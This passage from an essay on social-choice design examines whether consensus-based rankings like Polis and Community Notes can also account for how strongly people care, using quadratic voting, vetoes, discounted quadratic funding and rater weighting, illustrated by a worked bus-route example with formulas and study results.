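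It is also not certain that bridging corrects the problem. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested five alternative rankings on Facebook, Reddit and X with 9,386 people for six months around the 2024 US election. Taken together, the five narrowed the gap between people's feelings about their own party and the other by about 1.5 points out of 100. The version closest to bridging replaced political posts with ones that a language model predicted both average Republicans and average Democrats would find valuable. Its effect was in the right direction but was not statistically significant. Only two versions had significant effects of their own. One promoted constructive posts and demoted toxic ones, and the other added news from reliable outlets.

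The experiment may understate what bridging could do, because it changed only what people saw on desktop computers and couldn't change what politicians and journalists chose to post, which was Ovadya's main concern. Still, the two versions that worked best selected posts by their content or source rather than by approval from both sides. That makes it harder to argue that leaving intensity out of the votes is what protects people from outrage.

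Even if bridging works as intended, the defence shows only that anger expressed through clicks is a bad measure in several ways. For example, when Milli and colleagues asked people whether they wanted to see tweets like the ones in the study, the political tweets chosen by the algorithm did worse than those from the chronological feed. People were engaging with material they didn't particularly want.

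How angry an online post sounds doesn't reliably show how angry its writer is. Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues (2023), in *Overperception of moral outrage in online social networks*, contacted people within 15 minutes of their tweeting about a contentious political topic and asked how outraged they had felt. Other people then read the tweets and guessed how outraged the writers had been. In each of three studies, the guesses were about 0.6 points higher on a seven-point scale than the writers' own ratings. There was no such gap for happiness. Carriere (2026), in *A comment on "Overperception of moral outrage in online social networks"*, reproduced the results after correcting an error that had duplicated some of the data.

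Someone who really is angry may have nothing at stake. *Social media users experience more political hostility*, a survey covering many countries, found that people driven by status were hostile both online and face to face. A cleaner with a lot at stake may be at work and post nothing. A system that measured stake well would give her more influence and the status-seekers less, so the failures of engagement ranking don't count against such a system.

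The failures count against a voluntary button for strong feelings, since the people who post most would probably press it most. But ignoring anger completely also has a drawback. *Moral Outrage Shapes Commitments Beyond Attention* (2026), which examined YouTube videos from major news outlets in South Korea and the United States, found that outrage encouraged deeper forms of engagement. It warned that this could worsen polarization, but also recognised that outrage helps hold institutions to account. For example, patients who learn that their bus will no longer stop at the clinic have good reason to be outraged.

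### Protecting high stakes outside the ranking

Organisers could keep every vote equal and still protect people like these patients from the majority, by not letting the ranking decide certain outcomes. Brighouse and Fleurbaey derive rights and vetoes from the same principle as weighted votes. They argue that decisions about what somebody thinks or where they live affect that person far more than anyone else, so that person should have almost all the power over those decisions. They also see judicial review and second chambers as ways of protecting minorities with a lot to lose.

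The city could decide before the consultation that no bus proposal may cut off access to medical treatment unless the affected patients consent. The proposal to skip the clinic would then need their consent, even with a Polis score of 0.869, and the other proposals would be ranked as before. The rule would protect the patients even though they never form an opinion group of their own.

Such a rule avoids several problems with weights. Officials have to recognise when someone has a very large stake, but they don't have to measure everyone's feelings on one scale. If the test is an observable fact, such as regular treatment at the clinic, people gain nothing by exaggerating their feelings.

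But vetoes favour whoever benefits from things as they are. If the woman beside the terminus had a veto to protect her sleep, she could stop the late bus, and the cleaner would lose her job. Somebody also has to decide which interests deserve protection, and that may be the same majority. Such rules work best when only one side has a lot to lose. If the city can pay for the night bus only by cancelling a daytime route that other disabled residents depend on, both groups could claim the same right, and somebody would have to compare their losses after all.

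## Can a ranking reward both agreement across groups and strength of feeling?

A ranking can reward both by weighting each vote by how much the voter cares, then combining the groups' approval rates as before. Finding weights that measure caring reasonably well is harder, as is deciding how far they should move the ranking. In the bus example, saving the night bus takes larger weights than most ballots would allow.

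### Measuring how much people care

In the most useful test of different ballots, Cavaillé and colleagues randomly gave 3,551 American adults one of three questionnaires in October 2018. All three covered the same ten policies, which ranged from gun control to parental leave. One used a plain scale, on which respondents said whether they favoured or opposed each policy, and then whether they did so a great deal, moderately or a little. Another added a question about how important the issue was to the respondent personally, and the team multiplied the two answers.

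The third used quadratic voting. Each respondent had 100 credits to spend on votes for or against the ten policies, and casting $n$ votes on one policy cost $n^2$ credits. One vote cost one credit, three cost nine, and ten cost all 100.

The team then compared the answers with what people did. Respondents could promise part of a possible $100 lottery prize to a campaign group on either side of gun control or immigration. Four months later, 1,569 of them took a second survey, in which they could write to the Senate about bills on abortion and the minimum wage. They could also change a gift to another participant after learning that the recipient had supported immigration but opposed gun control. The team measured that change in dollars and as a share of the gift, which made six outcomes in all.

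A good measure of intensity should give higher scores to people who act on their opinions. The table shows how much better than the plain scale the other two ballots did at this, in standard deviations of each outcome:

| Outcome | Quadratic voting | Importance question |
|---|---|---|
| Donation, gun control | +0.59 | +0.20 |
| Donation, immigration | +0.37 | +0.19 |
| Letter, minimum wage | +0.03 | +0.08 |
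| Letter, abortion | +0.68 | +0.38 |
| Changed gift, in dollars | +0.46 | +0.39 |
| Changed gift, as a share | +0.98 | +0.38 |

In the 2022 working paper, Cavaillé and colleagues reported that quadratic voting significantly outperformed the plain scale on three of the six outcomes, while the importance question did so on none. In the published article, separate tests still showed no significant gain from the importance question. But the joint models behind the table, which account for how a fixed budget links a person's answers, showed gains on three outcomes, compared with four for quadratic voting. Judging by the standard errors, two of the importance question's three gains were borderline.

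Quadratic voting probably did better because it separated people who gave the same answer on the plain scale. Most respondents chose the strongest support for gun control on that scale, which put those who would give money to the cause in the same category as those who wouldn't. When respondents voted with credits, those who would give money tended to cast more votes.

The finding that Republicans care more than Democrats about fiscal discipline comes from the same data. Cavaillé and colleagues looked at the roughly eight in ten respondents who opposed neither a federal spending cap nor paid parental leave. Among them, 55 per cent of Republicans and 30 per cent of Democrats cast at least three votes for the cap. Somebody who cared equally about all ten policies would cast about three votes on each. About a third of each party cast at least three votes for parental leave. Answers to the importance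 question showed no gap between the parties over the cap.

Still, quadratic voting clearly outperformed the importance question only for the gun donations, and the second survey was too small to show which was better. Quadratic voting also added noise along with information. Of the respondents assigned to it, 6 per cent dropped out, most of them when asked to watch a 90-second video explaining the method, compared with 1 per cent for the other questionnaires. Polis participants might be even less patient, since they are used to pressing one of three buttons.

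Quarfoot, von Kohorn and colleagues (2017), in *Quadratic voting in the wild*, also found initial evidence that quadratic voting shows the most intensely motivated respondents more clearly than a plain scale does. Crowd Dynamics Lab (2022), a research group's website, describes two experiments that compared survey answers with how people would share out $35 in winnings. Quadratic answers matched the donations significantly better than plain scales did, and medium and large budgets worked better than small ones. Neither this group nor Cavaillé and colleagues could tell whether the quadratic formula matters or whether any tight budget would work as well.

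Researchers can also try to measure intensity without asking about it. People tend to decide faster when they clearly prefer one side, so *Who Likes It More?* (2025) uses survey response times to rank how strongly different populations feel. Polis could easily record these times, but they might mislead. The cleaner with a job to lose tapped "agree" and moved on, and her haste could be misread as strong feeling.

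### What a budget can and can't reveal

The squared price should make the number of votes follow how much people care. Lalley and Weyl (2014), in *Nash Equilibria for Quadratic Voting*, analysed a version in which voters pay for votes. Suppose each extra vote raises a side's chance of winning by $p$. A voter who would gain $u$ from winning then gains $pu$ from each vote. After $v$ votes, the next small fraction of a vote costs $2v$ per unit, so the voter stops buying when

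$$2v=pu,\qquad\text{or}\qquad v=\frac{pu}{2}$$

Someone who cares twice as much buys twice as many votes. With a flat price per vote, a voter would instead buy none or as many as they could afford.

This reasoning requires $p$ to be the same for everyone. Lalley and Weyl show that it is nearly, though not exactly, the same for most voters. For two voters picked at random, the ratio between their values of $p$ gets closer to 1 as the electorate grows.

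Survey credits differ from money because they can't buy anything else. *Fixed-budget and Multiple-issue Quadratic Voting* (2024) calls a fixed budget spread over several issues arguably the likeliest form of quadratic voting in practice. Suppose somebody has $B$ credits and would gain or lose $u_k$ from statement $k$, and an extra vote matters equally on every statement. Their best plan is to cast

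$$v_k=u_k\sqrt{\frac{B}{\sum_j u_j^2}}$$

votes on it. If every one of that person's gains and losses were ten times as large, the votes would be exactly the same. Credits can therefore show which matters a person cares about most, but not whether that person has more at stake than a neighbour.

Even so, vote budgets can help when voters use them to make decisions. Casella and Sanchez (2018), in *Storable Votes and Quadratic Voting*, asked two samples of Californians about four proposals that campaigners were preparing for the 2016 ballot. One sample used quadratic voting, and the other used storable votes, which let people divide a fixed stock of votes among the proposals. Both methods sometimes let a minority win, and both produced higher total welfare than majority voting.

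### A combined score

To put such votes into a bridging ranking, let $w_{is}$ be the weight of person $i$'s vote on statement $s$. Each group's approval rate becomes the total weight of those who agree divided by the total weight of everyone who votes, and the score multiplies these rates:

$$C_w(s)=\prod_g\frac{\sum_{i\in g,\ i\text{ agrees}}w_{is}}{\sum_{i\in g,\ i\text{ votes}}w_{is}}$$

If all the weights are 1, this is the Polis score without the added 1 and 2. In the bus example, with groups of 60 and 40, statement P (explain bus changes better) then scores 0.9 × 0.85 = 0.765, and statement Q (keep the night bus) scores 0.55 × 0.45 = 0.2475.

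Suppose that six of the ten wheelchair users who depend on the night bus are in the large group and four are in the small one. If each of their votes on Q has weight $w$ and every other vote has weight 1, then

$$C_w(Q)=\frac{27+6w}{54+6w}\times\frac{14+4w}{36+4w}$$

| Weight $w$ | Where the weight might come from | Q's score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An ordinary Polis vote | 0.248 |
| 1.7 | 100 credits each for three statements | 0.283 |
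| 7 | 100 credits each for about fifty statements | 0.472 |
| 10 | A whole budget, against single votes from everyone else | 0.542 |
| 31 | No budget | 0.765 |
| 50 | The ten users' actual gain | 0.838 |

Q overtakes P only when the weight reaches about 31, which would cost 961 credits. With 100 credits, the weight can't exceed 10. If the ten spend everything on Q, they also have no credits left for P, which they all support. They then drop out of P's count, and P's score falls to 0.741, still well above Q's 0.542. If the software instead counted them as passing on P, P's score would fall to 0.6 and P would still win.

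The limit of 10 assumes that everyone else casts only one vote on Q. People who care equally about every statement would spread their credits evenly, which with three statements gives them about 5.8 votes on each. A wheelchair user's ten votes on Q would then count only 1.7 times as much as theirs. In general, with $m$ statements this advantage is at most $\sqrt m$, so Q would need a consultation with more than 700 statements to overtake P this way. In practice, even people who care strongly about one statement may cast fewer than ten votes on it, since few respondents in the Cavaillé experiment cast more than seven on one policy.

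The budget limits exaggeration, because an opponent who casts ten votes against the night bus has no credits left for the other statements. But it also limits how strongly people in real need can express that need. The ten users gain 50 times as much as their neighbours, and they can't show this on a ballot that gives everyone the same 100 credits. A bigger budget for everyone wouldn't help, since everyone else could cast more votes too.

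A budget also doesn't stop the retired campaigner from putting all his credits into buses, which would be an honest answer because he cares about little else.

### Easier to block than to promote

The same formula works much better for the dialysis patients. Statement R (skip the clinic) has 95 per cent support in both groups, with three opponents in one and two in the other. If each opponent's vote has weight $w$, its score is

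$$C_w(R)=\left(\frac{19}{19+w}\right)^2$$

R's score falls from 0.9025 to 0.746 when $w$ is 3, which puts it below P. A weight of 3 is possible even if everyone else spreads their credits evenly, provided the consultation has at least nine statements. At a weight of 10, R's score falls to 0.429.

The difference comes from how many opponents R and Q have. R has few, so tripling their weight nearly triples the opposition's share. Q has 49, and the ten users' votes have to outweigh almost all of them before either group's approval rate gets close to 0.9.

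So a weighted product can protect a few people from a popular proposal that would hurt them badly, but it does little for a contested proposal that a few people badly need. The protection is also open to abuse. Three votes use only nine credits, so five people who merely disliked R could push it down just as far and still have most of their credits left.

The score still rewards bridging, because strong feeling in one group can't make up for a lack of support in the other. If all ten night-bus users were in the large group, the small group's approval rate would stay at 0.45, and Q could never score higher than that, however much weight those users had. This should reassure anyone who worries that counting intensity would bring back the rewards for outrage, though an angry group could still use its weight to block items.

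But the combined score can still reward bland statements. It compares supporters with opponents within each group, so a group in which everyone agrees has an approval rate of 1 whether its members are overjoyed or barely interested. A statement about painting bus stops green would still get a perfect score if everyone supported it. The score also wouldn't show that Republicans care more than Democrats about a spending cap, because multiplying every weight in a group by ten leaves that group's approval rate unchanged.

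An average of votes would reflect such differences. A ranking could count votes for a statement as positive and votes against as negative, divide each group's total by its number of members, and use the lowest result as the score. Suppose the ten users cast ten votes each for Q and none for P, the five patients cast nine each against R, and in every other case a person casts one vote on a statement. Q then scores 0.8, P 0.6 and R at most 0.5, so the statements rank in the same order as they do by total welfare.

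That success depends on how everyone else spends their credits. If all the other residents cast five votes on each statement, P scores 3 and Q scores 0. With evenly spread credits, Q overtakes P only when there are more than 64 statements. That is still far fewer than the roughly 700 required under the weighted product.

An average also relies on a credit representing the same strength of feeling in both groups. Cavaillé and colleagues ask whether two people who each spend nine credits on a policy care about it equally, and leave the question open.

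### Discounting people who usually agree

Another weakness of budgets is that people can trade votes. Ten people with ten different causes can each spend 100 credits to cast ten votes for their own cause. If each person instead spends ten credits on every cause, they cast about 3.2 votes for each, so every cause gets about 32 votes for the same total number of credits. *Fixed-budget and Multiple-issue Quadratic Voting* also explores ways for voters to collude.

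One response is to give less weight to support from people who tend to act together. *Designing Pluralistic Mechanisms for Quadratic Funding* (Miller, Weyl and Erichsen, 2023) summarises a paper that developed this idea for quadratic funding, a way of dividing subsidies among projects. It notes that a social media platform could apply the same principle by considering who likes a post, which is close to bridging.

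In quadratic funding, people donate to projects and a sponsor adds money. If person $i$ gives $c_i$ to a project, the project's total funding is

$$F=\Big(\sum_i\sqrt{c_i}\Big)^2$$

A hundred people who give $1 each bring the project $10,000, while one person who gives $100 brings it only $100. In practice the sponsor has a fixed pot and scales the subsidies to fit. The formula rewards both the number of supporters and the size of their gifts, but a project's many friends can each give a little and draw money away from other projects. Sympathy can have the same effect, since crowds who donate on behalf of one beneficiary can take the pot from a project that benefits two people.

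Miller, Weyl and Kanich (2025), in *Fair Decisions through Plurality*, describe a version that Gitcoin, a platform for funding open-source software and other public goods, has used since late 2023. It goes through every pair of social groups, $g$ and $h$, and counts only donations from people who belong to one but not the other:

$$\text{subsidy}=\sum_g\sum_h\sqrt{\Big(\sum_{i\in g\setminus h}c_i\,w_{ig}\Big)\Big(\sum_{j\in h\setminus g}c_j\,w_{jh}\Big)}$$

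Here $w_{ig}$ is how strongly person $i$ belongs to group $g$. Before scaling, four people who give $1 each attract a subsidy of $12 if they are all in different groups, $4 if they are split evenly between two groups, and nothing if they are all in one group.

Of the 38 funding rounds that Gitcoin facilitated after introducing this option, 32 used it alone or blended with the ordinary formula. Those 32 rounds distributed about $4 million. The researchers interviewed eight volunteers who managed rounds. All eight thought the option distributed money better, and six had complained that the ordinary formula rewarded popularity. Half of them worried that the option gave people less reason to take part.

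In simulations with 25 people and one project, it also produced at least as much welfare as the ordinary formula, even when the groups poorly reflected who cared about whom. This is encouraging, but the people who designed the method also ran the tests. An earlier version with stronger mathematical guarantees had failed in practice.

Miller and colleagues also extend the method to quadratic voting, and Miller, Kanich and Weyl (2024), in *A Case Study in Plural Governance Design*, propose it for public decisions more generally, including decisions about AI alignment. Applying the funding formulas directly to credits in the bus example shows what the discount does to intensity. Suppose the night-bus users put all 100 credits into Q, and every other supporter spends one credit on each statement they like:

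| Subsidy formula | P | Q |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary quadratic funding | 6,006 | 18,840 |
| Discounted, with the two opinion groups | 76 | 1,019 |

Q gets about three times as much as P under the ordinary formula and about 13 times as much under the discounted one. The discount weakens the advantage of having many supporters in the same group, but credits within a group add up, so ten people with 100 credits each count for far more than 41 people with one each. This helps the wheelchair users, but it also brings back much of the reason to put everything into one cause, which the squared price was supposed to remove. Both formulas count only support, so the dialysis patients would have no way to oppose R.

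Gitcoin groups donors by the projects they support, so people who independently favor the same projects look like a coordinated bloc. One round manager objected that these people lose influence. Miller and colleagues accept this as part of the design, since the mathematics is the same for natural and planned coordination.

The objection matters more for people with a shared need. Wheelchair users may support the same statements because they face the same broken lifts and missing ramps. If the software put the ten in their own group, Q's subsidy would fall from 1,019 to 604. Q would still be well ahead of P, but the ten would lose two fifths of their effect because their circumstances are alike.

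### Weighting raters by consistency

The quality-sensitive model that Goyal and colleagues propose for Community Notes also gives raters unequal weight, but not because of how much they care. It adds one number for each rater, $\rho_u$, to the usual formula:

$$\hat r_{un}=\mu+i_u+\rho_u i_n+f_u f_n$$

This number measures how closely a person's ratings follow the quality of notes after the model accounts for leniency and viewpoint. With everything else fixed, the note's score becomes

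$$i_n=\frac{\sum_u\rho_u d_{un}}{\sum_u\rho_u^2+\lambda}$$

where $d_{un}$ is the part of the rating that leniency and viewpoint don't explain. If every $\rho_u$ is 1, this is the current rule. Otherwise, a rater at 1.5 who changes a rating from 0 to 1 moves the score five times as far as a rater at 0.3.

The model estimates the quality of notes from everyone's ratings, without a list of correct answers, and at the same time estimates which raters' judgments fit those estimates. Goyal and colleagues tested it on 45 million ratings of 365,000 notes from the six months before the 2024 US presidential election. For notes with many ratings, it matched the current model's accuracy with 26 to 40 per cent fewer ratings. In artificial data where the researchers knew which raters were good, the model gave a good rater more weight than a bad one over 94 per cent of the time.

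Those gains are useful because many notes wait a long time for enough ratings. They also show that a bridging algorithm can weight people unequally and still keep viewpoint separate from quality. But consistency may be nearly the opposite of intensity. A passionate partisan who rates by side rather than quality will probably get a low weight, and so might a patient who disagrees with most raters about a rare disease because they know more about it.

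Replacing $\rho_u$ with a weight for how much a rater has at stake would be hard in practice, although the formula would be easy to write. Each rater has a single $\rho_u$ for all notes, but the same person may have a great deal at stake in a note about dialysis and nothing in one about football. The model can also learn consistency from the ratings, whereas they contain no information about stake.

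### Using importance without weighting votes

Organisers could keep the consensus score unchanged and publish beside it a second list of the statements participants mark as important. The importance mark that the makers of Polis once proposed would be enough for this. Limiting each person to three marks would stop anyone from marking everything.

The list would be more useful if it separated supporters from opponents. In the bus example, Q might have ten marks, all from supporters, and R five, all from opponents, while P might have none. If the organiser saw that everyone who called R important opposed it, they would have good reason to find out why before moving the bus route. Compiling the list would not require anyone to decide how many minutes of other people's time a missed dialysis session is worth. The organiser would still have to ask the five opponents for their reasons, because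 they might simply be annoyed.

The second list helps only if somebody reads it. In a social media feed or a training reward, software acts on a single score, so a separate list would have no effect.

Importance could also help decide which disagreements a ranking tries to bridge. Participants could rate the importance of each statement, and their ratings could supply the weights that Blair and colleagues suggest for the splits in their formula. If $\omega_y$ is how important people on average consider statement $y$, and $b_y(x)$ is how well $x$ does across the split that $y$ creates, the score becomes

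$$B(x)=\frac{\sum_y\omega_y\,b_y(x)}{\sum_y\omega_y}$$

In the town with ten statements about bus colours and one about the hospital, two people who differ only over the hospital disagree on 1/11 of the statements, while two who differ over every colour disagree on 10/11. If people consider the hospital ten times as important as each colour, weighting the statements by importance gives both pairs a disagreement of one half. A proposal that unites people who disagree about the hospital would then get much more credit for doing so.

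These weights are averages over all participants, so one person who exaggerates can hardly change them, and exaggerating doesn't directly help either side of a dispute. But the weights don't give the wheelchair users more influence. To lower the scores of platitudes, organisers could also multiply each statement's score by its own importance. That would lower the score of the statement about green bus stops, but also the score of the one about monthly brake checks.

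Decision-makers might not act differently even if they knew how strongly people felt. In *Does Quadratic Voting for Survey Research Improve Policy-Making and Decision Outcomes?*, Bassetti, Chen and Dias describe a small pilot in Brisbane. They randomly assigned each suburb to a plain scale or quadratic voting, surveyed residents about local issues, and sent a summary to the suburb's councillor. The quadratic summaries showed each resident as a bubble sized by how much that person cared.

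The researchers expected councillors who saw the bubbles to vote more in line with residents' preferences. They found almost no difference, with a slope relating councillors' votes to residents' preferences of 0.74 for quadratic voting and 0.71 for the plain scale. The pilot could easily have missed a modest effect, because it included only about 25 councillors, some of whom may have followed their party regardless of the survey results. It also measured agreement with residents overall, so it couldn't show whether councillors gave more attention to a few people who cared a great deal.
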